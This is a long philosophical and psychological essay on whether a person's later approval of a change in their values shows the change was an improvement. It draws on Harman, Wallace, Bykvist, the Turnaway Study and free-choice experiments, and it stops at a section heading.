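# Does Later Approval Show That a Change of Values Was an Improvement?

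## Why later approval is weak evidence of improvement

Later approval, or retrospective endorsement, is a person's or society's favourable verdict on a past change in its own values. A value change is a change in what someone cares about or holds to be good, as distinct from a change in factual belief, although the two often occur together. New parents, for example, often rearrange their core preferences and life goals around the child, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes. Religious conversion, emigration and long vocational training can have similar effects. People who have changed in these ways tend to say afterwards that the change was good.

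People who approve of a change in their values judge it by values they acquired in the change. This makes it hard to say how much anyone else should conclude from their approval. The question matters in practice to someone deciding whether to go through the same change, to a friend or doctor advising them, and to a government whose policy will alter what its citizens want.

"Earlier self" and "later self" here mean the same person before and after a change of values. Progress is a change of values for the better, and drift is any other change of values, whatever those who changed think of it. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell write about whole societies, but their analysis of claims of progress fits individuals too. Such a claim has a descriptive part, that a certain change happened, and a normative part, that it led to a morally better state of affairs.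 When a convert praises a conversion, usually nobody doubts the descriptive part, so the praise matters only as evidence for the normative part. Buchanan and Powell also treat progress as improvement on the status quo, with no fixed endpoint, so one can ask whether a change was progress without knowing what a perfect set of values would look like.

### Beliefs, refinements and replacements

Some apparent changes of value are only corrections of fact. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, gives the example of someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box nearby because they believe it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it but still like chocolates. Ammann argues that new information about how to serve a fixed, deeper value such as pleasure cannot explain every change of values, because people keep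 meeting situations they have never considered and nobody starts life with hidden preferences about all of them.

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of real value change: refinement, development and replacement. Clara refines a value. She used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and she now also counts deception without literal falsehood as dishonest. Bob develops a value when he comes to value compassion while continuing to value courage. Anna replaces a value. She used to eat meat, but became a vegetarian after changing her view of the moral standing of animals. Ammann does not insist that the three kinds are exclusive or complete, and actual cases are often mixed. For example, someone like Anna would probably also have learned some facts about farms.

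Later approval is stronger evidence in some of these cases than in others. The person with the yellow box can defend the change of mind by opening the box, and their earlier self would have agreed on seeing inside. Clara still appeals to honesty, which her earlier self also valued, so her earlier self could at least follow the argument and might accept it. But her approval is still open to doubt. Ammann points out that she could have refined the same value differently, for instance by forming a view on white lies or on whether it matters that someone tells the truth only reluctantly. Whichever way she went, she might well have concluded that honesty had meant this all along.

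Later approval is most suspect when one value has replaced another. Bob still values courage, so he has a partial check on his change, since he could notice if compassion had made him timid by his old standard. Anna has no such check on the question where she and her earlier self disagree, because she no longer holds the view from which she would have objected.

### How an acquired value becomes the standard

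Suppose, to fill in Ammann's example, that Anna used to choose her meals by taste and price, without considering what happened to the animal. By that standard, giving up meat would have had drawbacks and no benefits. Then she comes to think that animal suffering matters, and a friend asks whether this change in her values was for the better.

To answer, Anna has to compare her two ways of eating by some standard of what is good. The only standard she now holds on this question gives weight to animals. By that standard, her old dinners involved a wrong that her new ones avoid, so she replies that she has improved. She has applied her values correctly, without laziness or dishonesty. But her reply follows from holding those values, whether or not they are good.

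Suppose a lifelong vegetarian stops believing that animals matter. By his new standard, avoiding meat was a pointless sacrifice, and he is glad to have stopped. He approves of his change as sincerely as Anna approves of hers, but at most one of them has moved towards a better view of animals.

People tend to approve of having acquired the values they hold, because they judge by those values. This pattern is called self-ratification. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) has a sceptic about moral progress argue that people who accept the mainstream values of their own day will naturally rate those values above earlier ones. The sceptic calls this "pretty close to just being an analytic truth", meaning a statement that is true purely because of what its words mean. Someone who had grown up with Spartan warrior values, and accepted them, would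 think that the modern reader had gone wrong.

Schwitzgebel makes the sceptic's view precise by imagining that a culture's values consist of twenty-six settings, each between −1 and +1, that shift at random over time. These changes are not progress, but they would look like it to anyone living at the end. For illustration, suppose one setting moves up or down by 0.1 at each step, with equal chances, ignoring the limits at −1 and +1. The average squared distance between the setting and its final position is then 0.01 times the number of steps left, which is 0.10 with ten steps left, 0.05 with five, and zero at the end. Observers at the end who measure the past against their own position will therefore see, on average, a steady approach to what they consider the right answer, wherever the setting happened to stop.

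Schwitzgebel contrasts this with the theory that values tend to improve. If they do, cultures that start with different values should move towards certain shared ones and rarely leave them for long. Historians could in principle look for this pattern, but they would need a record of how values changed over centuries. Knowing how satisfied each generation was with its own values would not help them choose between the theories, since both predict satisfaction.

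In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) rejects the sceptical argument. Sauer grants that people who had ended up in moral error might feel just as sure of themselves, but denies that moral change is typically an arbitrary swap of one outlook for another. Modern physics grew out of the beliefs it displaced, partly because those beliefs kept failing, and Sauer thinks later moral outlooks have often grown out of earlier ones through similar learning and struggle. This is a good objection to the conclusion that nobody can ever know of any moral improvement, but it does much less to show that approval is good evidence. Sauer's argument relies on the history of the change, and a person who can explain what they learned, and how, has offered more than approval.

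Self-ratification also has exceptions. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) describes a person who will regret marrying and will equally regret staying single. If they marry, they will take on perfectionist ideas about marriage and find that their own falls short. If they stay single, they will hold less exacting ideas and wish they had married. So a change in people's lives sometimes gives them the standard by which they condemn it. More commonly, people keep most of their old values and can judge the change by those. Anna might come to regret her vegetarianism if she lost a friend over it. Because such regret is possible, approval can be some evidence of improvement.

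### Approval as a likelihood ratio

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The strength of later approval as evidence is therefore measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the person approves if the change was an improvement, divided by the probability that the person approves if it was drift. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the change was an improvement by this ratio gives the odds after learning that the person approves.

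The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In both rows, improvement and drift are considered equally likely before the person's verdict is known. "Regret" covers every case in which the person does not approve.

| | Approval if improvement | Approval if drift | Likelihood ratio of approval | Chance of improvement after approval | Chance of improvement after regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
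| Approval comes almost regardless | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Approval seldom follows drift | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 76% | 7% |

In the upper row, 95% of people who have improved approve of their change, and so do 90% of those who have drifted. The ratio is about 1.06, so approval raises the probability of improvement only from 50% to about 51%. In the lower row, people who have improved approve just as often, but only 30% of those who have drifted do, so approval raises the probability to 76%. Knowing that nearly everyone who improved is pleased with the change is therefore no use without also knowing how many people would be pleased with a change for the worse.

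With the upper pair of figures, 5% of those who improved will regret the change, compared with 10% of those who drifted. Regret is therefore twice as likely after drift, and it lowers the probability of improvement from 50% to 33%, while approval under the same assumptions raises it by little more than one percentage point. But regret occurs in only 7.5% of cases, so someone who asks around will mostly hear approval, which is weak evidence.

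Regret is not always more informative than approval. If people were hard to please, and approved half the time after an improvement but only one time in twenty after drift, approval would raise the probability that the change was an improvement from 50% to 91%, while regret would lower it only to 34%. And Bykvist's reluctant spouse will regret either choice, so regretting the one they made is no evidence of whether it was the better one.

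Later approval also does little to reduce initial suspicion. If a listener thinks a change has only a 20% chance of having been an improvement, perhaps because a manipulative group caused it, an approval of the upper kind should raise that to about 21%. Hearing from more people helps only if their verdicts are independent. Ten independent approvals, each with a ratio of about 1.06, would raise a 50% chance to about 63%. If all ten people approve because they now share the same standard, the other nine approvals add almost no evidence.

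The calculation assumes that whether a change was an improvement is a separate question from whether the changed person approves of it. This doesn't require objective moral facts. The standard for improvement could be, for example, what the person would value after learning more and thinking longer, as long as it isn't the person's approval itself. If improvement simply meant approval, the probability of approval would be 1 after an improvement and 0 after drift, so a single approval would prove that the change was an improvement.

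### When attitudes help to make a life good

Hardly anyone would say that about moral questions. Anna's contentment does not decide what she owes chickens. A milder version of the idea has serious defenders when it is applied to well-being, meaning what is good for the person whose life it is. Bykvist describes a family of such views. On desire theories, a thing is good for someone if they want it or have some other positive attitude towards it. On endorsement theories, a good life combines things worth having with the person's own endorsement of them.

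If any of these views is right, an emigrant who loves her new life is better off partly because she loves it, so her approval is part of what makes the change good for her as well as a sign that it was. The objection that she would have approved anyway also loses some of its force, because her satisfaction still benefits her even if it was bound to come.

But such a theory has to say whose attitudes count, which is not obvious when attitudes change. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life the philosopher chooses, they will come to prefer it to the other. Suppose the better life is the one that a person's actual preferences favour. Then the philosopher's choice determines which life is better. Bykvist objects that this is useless to someone still deciding, because they would have to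 know what they were going to do before they could work out what they ought to do.

Bykvist doubts that the two possible selves would agree even if both were fully informed. What a person would want with full information still depends on their character, and the choice between Oxford and Sweden will shape that character. People also have ideals for their future that don't depend on whether they will still care about them then. Someone who now wants to be honest and healthy wants this even for a future in which they have become dishonest and lazy, and hearing that they will be happy with themselves by then would not reassure them.

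Bykvist proposes comparing how strongly a person would favour each life while leading it, and illustrates a choice like the philosopher's with numbers. In the first life, the person feels neutral about that life, a score of 0, and gives the alternative −2. In the second, they give their own life 8 and the alternative 6. They prefer the life they have in both cases, so that preference is no reason to choose one life over the other. Bykvist instead compares the 0 with the 8, which favours the second life. Even on a theory that builds well-being out of attitudes, then, the fact that someone prefers what they became may show very little. One would also need to know how strongly they favour their life and compare that strength of feeling between two possible selves with different characters, which Bykvist acknowledges is controversial to measure.

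To keep the problem manageable, Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life, but real value changes happen partway through one. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses the later stages of dementia, when people may lose their attachment to things that used to matter to them. Whoever makes decisions for them must go by either their former values or their present perspective. Franklin-Hall observes that we ordinarily don't consult what a person used to care about to decide what is best for them now, yet many feel some pull to do so in dementia. A theory on which attitudes help to make a life good has to weigh the earlier self's attitudes against the later self's. It cannot do that by citing the later self's approval, because that approval is one of the two attitudes in dispute.

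To judge how much a particular approval shows, one can ask the following questions in order. First, does the person approve of the outcome or of the decision to change? Second, how much would they have approved anyway, because they made the choice, got used to the result, misremembered the past or had no alternative? Third, did pressure or indoctrination produce the approval, and do people who changed in the opposite direction approve just as warmly? Fourth, what would the earlier self say, so far as that self could have understood the change, and do both selves agree? If a whole public approves of a policy, one must also ask how far the policy created the support that people now cite in its favour.

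## Telling gladness about the result from a reason for the choice

People who approve of a past change may mean that they like the result, or that they were right to make the change. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, imagines a parent who bets a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can enjoy the money and still think the bet was indefensible. Lenman (2016), in *La Révolution est un bloc?*, discusses a similar case, in which a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport and the plane you miss crashes, killing everyone on board. You would be very glad that the friend let you down, but you might reasonably think less of the friend.

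In both cases the later verdict depends on something nobody knew at the time. If we ignore the jackpot and the crash, the parent and the friend clearly acted badly. Changes of value are harder to assess, because a person can come to approve of one without learning anything that would have altered the original decision.

### Harman's argument

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an ordinary choice between spending the evening working on a paper and going to a movie. Harman expects to be glad tomorrow of having worked, and concludes that working is the thing to do. "Glad" here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, with or without a pleasant feeling. The reasoning looks sound, and people also use it to choose between jobs.

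The inference from later gladness to a reason for the choice obviously fails in some cases. A drug might make people content with choices that seriously harm them, or an expedition might turn up misleading evidence that it had been worth the expense. Harman sets these cases aside and considers ones where the later gladness is reasonable and well informed.

One case, which the philosopher Derek Parfit had made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would be a better mother if she waited, and that a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education. But she also knows that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. In another case, the parents of a deaf baby called Stevie are considering whether to refuse a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve so that a deaf person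 can perceive sound. They expect him to become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has done much to shape his character and friendships, and they expect to love him as he is. In the last case, someone who is rather lazy and likes to challenge authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army will make this person tougher and more respectful, and they will come to value these traits.

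If the prospect of being glad is a reason to work on the paper, it seems to be a reason for the girl to conceive, for the parents to refuse the implant and for the recruit to enlist. Harman thinks the girl plainly should wait. She believes the argument for enlisting contains the same mistake as the argument for conceiving, though it may look better.

To find the mistake, Harman states a principle, called Reflection for Desires, that would make all these arguments work. Under this principle, a person should now prefer something to be true if they reasonably believe that they will later reasonably prefer it, and that they will then be in no worse a position to know or evaluate the facts.

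Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If I know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence as I have today, I will reasonably be 80% confident of rain on Sunday, I should arguably be 80% confident already, since my later self is in effect an expert on the matter. Harman points out that if this principle works, it does so because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about Sunday does not change between today and tomorrow. Preferences have no such fixed aim, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves.

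Once the girl has had her baby, she loves a particular child. She may admit that if she had waited, she would have had a different child, loved that one as much and raised it better. She still prefers that this child exist, and Harman considers that preference entirely reasonable. Before she conceives, she has no basis for the same preference because there is no such child to love. Reflection for Desires is therefore false, since she can predict at fourteen that she will reasonably prefer to have conceived, yet she should not prefer it then.

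The mother has not misjudged anything when she prefers having had her child. She can see that waiting would have been better, but it would be strange for her to try to wish her child away for that reason. This answers anyone who defends the principle by saying that love has warped her judgement and that a clear-headed person would always prefer the better outcome. Harman adds that her preference is reasonable in itself, not merely comforting.

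Other philosophers accept that attitudes shift in this way but explain the shift differently. Setiya, in *The Ethics of Existence* (2014), argues that people should often affirm an inadvisable decision to have a child because of the moral importance of someone's existence, not anyone's love. Golub, in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes* (2019), asks why people who could have had better lives so often don't wish for them, and appeals to both their personal attachments and the sense of identity they get from their own history.

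Harman's argument gives a reason for caution other than self-ratification. Unlike Anna, the new vegetarian, the young mother need not have changed her standards. She may still believe that girls of fourteen should not have babies, and may tell her own daughter so. Her approval is weak evidence because she would still approve even if she admitted that the decision was bad.

After a year in the Reserves, the recruit may judge character by a new standard. They may also be attached to the person they have become and unable to identify with the idler they would otherwise have been. Either would be enough to produce approval.

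Harman thinks that expecting to be glad about a choice is normally a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think it right. In most everyday cases, the same fact explains both why we will be glad and why the choice is right. For example, working on a paper will make things go better, which is why Harman will be glad to have done it and also why Harman should do it. But expected gladness is not a reason to think a choice right if the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, or would come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Most large changes of value involve such an attachment or inability.

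### Why being glad either way settles nothing

If the girl waits, she will probably have a child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will love Tommy, realise that he would not exist if she had conceived at fourteen, and be glad she waited. So she will be glad of her choice either way, but she can't conclude both that she should conceive now and that she shouldn't.

Harman also rejects the view that both choices are reasonable. Her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old is in a position to see this. She would be glad just as surely after the worse choice as after the better one, because she would love the child she then had, so her gladness is no sign that the two choices are equally good.

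Asking which choice would make a person more glad doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it so much that she won't be able to bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent. The worse choice would produce the stronger gladness, because people seldom feel as strongly about prudence as about their children. This is a problem for any proposal to settle such choices by strength of feeling, including Bykvist's suggestion to compare how strongly a person would favour each life while leading it.

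### The dispute over deafness

Harman holds that Stevie's parents should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's life in important ways and the distinctive experiences of Deaf culture do not make up for what is lost. Many people reject this view, and Harman acknowledges that it is controversial.

Howard disagrees. Deafness closes some possibilities and opens others, and Howard sees no sufficient reason to think the closed ones are better. Many of the hardships also depend on how other people and institutions accommodate deaf people, so parents need not treat them as fixed features of deafness. Howard adds that "cure" is misleading, since an implant at best approximates hearing. Deaf advocates object to judging implants by how well children speak. They would ask instead whether a child has full access to some language, spoken or signed. Early surgery may harm a child's development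 if it keeps the child from learning to sign. Some of these advocates think parents who choose early implantation make a mistake.

Harman's argument against Reflection for Desires holds whichever side of this disagreement is right. The girl's case refutes the principle on its own, and Stevie's case also refutes it as long as his parents are not required to prefer that he stay deaf. But Harman also wants to show that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they ought to care about. The girl's case cannot show this, because her decision was in one respect better for the child she has, who would not otherwise exist. Stevie would exist with or without the implant, so his case can support the stronger conclusion, but only if he would be better off hearing. If Howard is right, that conclusion loses its main support.

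Both sides agree that deaf adults can reasonably be glad to be deaf. Harman objects to a further inference that some deaf adults draw, from "everyone should be glad that I was not cured" to "everyone should have preferred this when I was a baby", and then to a rule for all deaf babies. When the parents decided, deafness had not yet shaped the child's character, so the reason for being glad did not yet exist. Howard thinks refusing the implant may well be right, but agrees that the parents' expected gladness is a bad argument for it.

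### How far back affirmation reaches

Robert Adams drew attention to such attitudes thirty years earlier, in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979), while discussing whether a good God could have permitted the evils of history. Adams observed that most of us would never have existed without many of those evils, which makes it awkward for people who are glad to be alive to wish them away. Adams also discussed Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, who might have had a better life with sight and hearing. But the projects, friendships and memories in that life would have been so different that Keller, having lived the actual one, had little reason to wish for the other.

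R. Jay Wallace developed a general theory of these attitudes in *The View from Here* (2013). In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he defines regret in the full sense as preferring, on balance, that something had not happened, and affirmation as preferring that it had not been otherwise. He compares both attitudes to intentions, because people who have them are committed to what they would do if they could decide the matter again. Someone who intends an end is committed to the necessary means, and Wallace argues that, in the same way, someone who affirms a person or project they are attached to is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that person or project to exist. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. The young mother affirms her child, who would not exist if she had decided to wait, so she is committed to affirming a decision that she should not have made.

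I can be glad that I took my umbrella, given that it rained, without having a view on whether it should have rained. Parents can celebrate the firefighter who rescued their children and still deeply regret the carelessness that started the fire. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace calls such attitudes conditional and contrasts them with the unconditional affirmation that usually accompanies love for a person or devotion to a central project.

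The philosopher Bernard Williams gives a well-known example of a devotion of the second sort in his essay *Moral Luck*. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family in France and goes to Tahiti to develop his talent, without knowing whether he will succeed. If he fails, he will have nothing to weigh against what he did to his family. If he succeeds, his whole life will be built around paintings he could not have made at home, and he will be unable, at the deepest level, to regret leaving. As Wallace reads the essay, Williams infers from this inability that success justifies the decision after the fact. Two of Wallace's commentators, Carla Bagnoli and Véronique Munoz-Dardé, dispute this reading and doubt that Williams was arguing from psychology to justification at all.

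Whatever Williams meant, Wallace denies that the inference works. Gauguin's attachment to his work explains why he can't wish he had stayed, just as the mother's love explains why she can't wish she had waited. Neither fact removes any of the objections to what they did. Thomas Nagel, in his 2014 review of Wallace's book for the London Review of Books, distinguishes the two cases. The chief objection to the girl's decision was that her child was entitled to better care than a fourteen-year-old could give. That child now prefers this life to never having lived, so nobody now wishes, on the child's behalf, that she had waited. Gauguin's family, however, still have their complaint. Wallace therefore thinks that Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent.

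Alan Thomas, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that Wallace can say this. On Wallace's account, the young mother cannot regret her decision because wholehearted affirmation rules out wholehearted regret. If Gauguin can feel drawn to both, it is unclear why she cannot. Thomas is also surprised by how little Wallace does to defend the affirmation dynamic, given how much depends on it.

An academic's career may need wealthy universities, which in Wallace's view depend on severe social and economic inequality, so academics who affirm their work are committed to affirming the inequality. Many people's ancestors met only because a war or famine had displaced them, and loving those people unconditionally would mean affirming the war or famine. Wallace accepts this conclusion and calls it a modest form of nihilism, because it commits people to affirming things that cannot deserve to be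 affirmed.

Jones, in *Regret and Affirmation*, does not go as far as Wallace. By Wallace's reasoning, Jones would have to affirm the Irish potato famine and the wars against the Maori, without which people Jones loves would not exist. Jones agrees that loving someone means taking joy in their existence, but sees no reason why it should also mean viewing the history that produced them through the same love. A person whose partner still deplores the famine could not complain of being loved too little for that reason. Nagel similarly suggests a statute of limitations, under which people may take the distant past as given and limit their affirmation and regret to what came after.

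Lenman asks what "necessary" means here. Suppose a father learns that someone has been selling his son heroin. He rushes out to confront the dealer, and a gas leak blows up the house behind him. Without the heroin he would be dead. He can still be glad to have survived and regret the drug dealing, since he can coherently wish that something else had got him out of the house. Wallace replies to similar objections that people can also have such wishes, but affirmation concerns what would actually have happened under the conditions of the time. The mother may wish she could have had this same child at thirty. But if she had waited, this child would not have existed, and knowing this, she prefers that she did not wait. Wallace concedes, however, that people can coherently love others while never affirming the conditions that produced them, and claims only that few manage it.

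Some people affirm whatever led to the life they love, as Wallace describes, and they will approve of the cause of their change however bad it was. Others can love their life without approving of what led to it. Two emigrants might both love their new lives after a war drove them abroad, yet one can't bring herself to wish the war undone, while the other says that he adores his wife and children and that the war was an unmitigated evil. They may have been equally lucky, so a listener who took the first emigrant's attitude as evidence about the war would be misled.

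### Deciding for someone else

Parents often defend a decision by telling a child, "You'll be glad I did it." The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard quotes, described parental paternalism as a wager that children will later recognise the wisdom of their parents' restrictions. Howard sees the appeal of this defence. Where people disagree about what is good for children, it makes parents consider the child's own attitudes. Parents can often predict those attitudes from the testimony of people who have been through something similar. Harman later defended the use of such testimony by women deciding whether to become mothers.

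But predicting that someone will be glad of a decision is not enough to justify it. Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old clown of the Fratellini family who said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. His father could have foreseen this gratitude, perhaps because he was equally pleased with his own upbringing, but he would still have had no right to break the boy's legs.

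Howard's remedy is to consider how the child would feel after each option, and whether each attitude would be trustworthy. If the father breaks his son's legs, the son may be glad, but he may only be making the best of a life with few other options, which is the problem of adaptive preference. If the father leaves the legs alone, the son will be glad of that too, and there is no comparable reason to distrust his gladness. So the son's predicted attitudes favour leaving his legs alone. The method gives no answer for Stevie, because Howard expects that Stevie would reasonably be glad of his parents' decision with or without the implant. His parents will have to decide on other grounds.

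The method also applies to one's own choices, and here Howard disagrees with Harman about the original example. Harman treats the expectation of being glad as a fairly good reason by itself, unless something defeats it. Howard thinks the argument for working on the paper persuades us only because we assume Harman would regret going to the movie. If the alternative were instead an evening catching up with an old friend, Harman would be equally glad to have done either, even though neither evening would transform anyone, and the expected gladness would no longer favour either choice.

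Howard seems to be right on this point, since gladness that would follow either choice has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even gladness after one option and regret after the other may not be conclusive. Harman considers whether there could be reasonable aversions, which would make someone reasonably regret the better choice, just as attachments make people reasonably glad of the worse one. She can't find a clear case and leaves the matter open.

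### Approval after an abortion and after the denial of one

The Turnaway Study, led by the demographer Diana Greene Foster at the University of California, San Francisco, came close to showing how people feel on both sides of a life-changing decision, which researchers rarely get to see. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers recruited women seeking abortions at 30 facilities across the United States. Some had an abortion just within the facility's limit on how far along a pregnancy could be, while others were turned away because they were just over it. A further group had abortions in the first trimester. The researchers interviewed the women by telephone every six months for five years.

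*Emotions and Decision Rightness over Five Years Following an Abortion* (Rocca et al., 2020) reported that at every interview, more than 95% of the women who had obtained an abortion said it had been the right decision for them. *Emotions over Five Years after Denial of Abortion in the United States* (Rocca et al., 2021) followed women whom abortion facilities had turned away. A week after the refusal, 65% still wished they could have had the abortion. That share fell to about 12% soon after the birth and 4% after five years.

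So nearly everyone in both groups came to accept the outcome they had, as we would expect from Harman's argument. Neither figure can therefore show which outcome was better for the women, whether an opponent of abortion cites the 4% in favor of the refusals or a supporter cites the 95% in favor of the abortions.

The two groups also answered different questions. Women who had an abortion were asked whether their decision had been right, while women who had been refused one were asked whether they still wished they had had it. A mother who no longer wishes this may simply love her child. She has not said that the facility was right to turn her away, or that she was wrong to ask. The study also compared the women's health and finances, which are more direct evidence of how the two outcomes differed.

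Only about 37.5% of the eligible women agreed to take part. Of the 956 who completed a first interview, roughly four in ten had dropped out by the end of the fifth year. David Reardon, a researcher who opposes abortion, argued in *The Embrace of the Proabortion Turnaway Study* (2018) that women who expected the subject to distress them were more likely to decline, and that the study would therefore overstate satisfaction. He also objected that "yes", "no" and "uncertain" are too crude a measure of how someone feels about an abortion. The study's researchers have replied that such participation is usual for studies that ask for years of interviews, and that the women resembled abortion patients nationally.

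The size of such a bias is unknown, but an example shows its possible effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the women who took part thought their abortion was right, and that only 80% of those who declined would have said so. The figure for all the eligible women would then be about 86%, which is nine percentage points lower than among participants but still a large majority.

### Questions to put to someone who approves

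Some questions help to show whether a person is giving a reason for the choice or expressing gladness about the result.

- Would they advise someone in the position they were once in to do the same? A mother who had her first child at fourteen, adores him and tells her daughter to wait has answered clearly. A "yes" is harder to interpret, since a convert will usually recommend conversion.
- Does their reason mention a person, a calling or a character that exists only because of the change? If so, ask what they would say in favour of the decision without mentioning it.
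- Did they have that reason when they chose, or did it depend on luck or on something they learned afterwards?
- How do they think they would feel now if they had chosen differently? If they would probably be just as glad, their gladness does not favour either choice.
- Did anyone else pay for the decision, and what do those people think of it? Gauguin's paintings gave his wife no reason to withdraw her complaint.

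## Estimating how much approval comes merely from having chosen

A mother can be glad she made a bad decision because it led to a child she loves. Many psychologists believe that people also come to like things more simply because they chose them, even trivial things like a poster or a snack. If so, people who choose to change their lives will like the result somewhat more because they chose it, whether or not it was an improvement. That part of their approval is no evidence that the change was good, so it helps to know how large it is.

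### Brehm's free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard method in 1956. Participants rate how much they like each of a set of goods, such as household appliances. The experimenter then offers them a choice between two of the goods, usually two they rated about equally, and they rate the whole set again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and over the next fifty years they found it many times, with goods ranging from art prints to jobs.

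The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions do not fit together. Someone who picks one of two appealing posters gives up the other's good points and accepts the flaws of their own. They can ease the discomfort by deciding that their poster was clearly better. This would explain why the ratings spread more after a close choice than after an easy one, which causes little discomfort.

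Daryl Bem's rival explanation, self-perception, is that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. A shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but has forgotten that she was in a hurry may conclude that she likes it.

### How unchanged preferences can produce the same result

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that Brehm's procedure would produce spreading even if nobody's liking had changed. Their proof assumes only that ratings measure liking imperfectly and that people tend to choose what they like.

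In an invented example, a hundred people each rate two posters 7 out of 10. Half of them really like the first poster at 8 and the second at 6, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each rating is one point too high or too low at random, and this time the errors happened to hide the difference. Everyone then chooses the poster they really like more. When they rate the posters again, the new errors average out, so the chosen poster scores 8 on average and the rejected one scores 6. It would look to an experimenter who saw only the ratings as if choosing had created the two-point gap.

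The false effect shrinks if people sometimes choose the poster they like less:

| Share who choose the poster they like more | Second rating of chosen poster | Second rating of rejected poster | Apparent effect of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 7.6 | 6.4 | 1.2 points |
| 50% (random choice) | 7.0 | 7.0 | none |

Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in a 2007 study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Children who seemed to like three stickers equally chose between two of them, then between the one they had rejected and the third. In the second choice, 37% took the sticker they had rejected. When the experimenter had instead given children one of the first two stickers, 53% took the other sticker from that pair over the third. Choosing seemed to have made children like the rejected sticker less.

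But suppose a child picks sticker A over sticker B. Only three orders of preference are consistent with that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. The third sticker, C, ranks above B in two of them. So if the children's preferences never changed, only about a third should choose B over C in the second round, which is close to what happened.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated Brehm's experiment 10,000 times with preferences held fixed. The simulated ratings spread apart after close choices but hardly at all after easy ones, as dissonance theorists would expect. When someone's first ratings of two items are far apart, the choice adds little information about which one the person prefers. The artefact could also explain why researchers had found spreading in patients with amnesia, who could not remember what they had chosen.

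### What remains after the correction

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some students chose between the two rankings, and others chose after both. A choice made after both rankings cannot affect them, so any spreading in that group must come from the artefact. Izuma and Murayama report that this group did show spreading, and that the students who chose earlier did not show reliably more. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, which was meant to make the choice feel more important, the early choosers showed more spreading, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

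In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues removed the artefact in another way. They asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that supposedly appeared on a screen too briefly to read. The screen had actually shown nonsense letters, so the choices could not reveal any existing preference. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

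Researchers usually express the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that corrected for the artefact and got a d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with a total of 2,191 participants and estimated d at 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that journals had inflated the estimate by publishing only successful studies.

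A d of 0.40 is a modest effect. Suppose we pick one person at random from a group whose choice could have affected their ratings and one from a comparison group whose choice could not have. If choosing had no effect, the first person would shift more towards the chosen item half the time. With a d of 0.40, and scores that follow a bell curve, this would happen about 61% of the time, or about 59% and 64% at the ends of Enisman and colleagues' interval. So choosing does seem to change liking, but many people in the first group will have shifted less than people in the comparison group.

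Some of this shift comes before the choice. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) asked some participants to rate pairs of snacks while they were still deciding between them. The ratings moved apart before people reported a choice, then moved partly back together soon afterwards. Larger shifts accompanied quicker, more confident and more consistent choices. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people refine rough estimates of what they like when they have to choose. If so, some of the added liking comes from thinking harder about the options rather than from rationalising the choice afterwards, and a listener should not discount it entirely.

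### A test with paid lotteries

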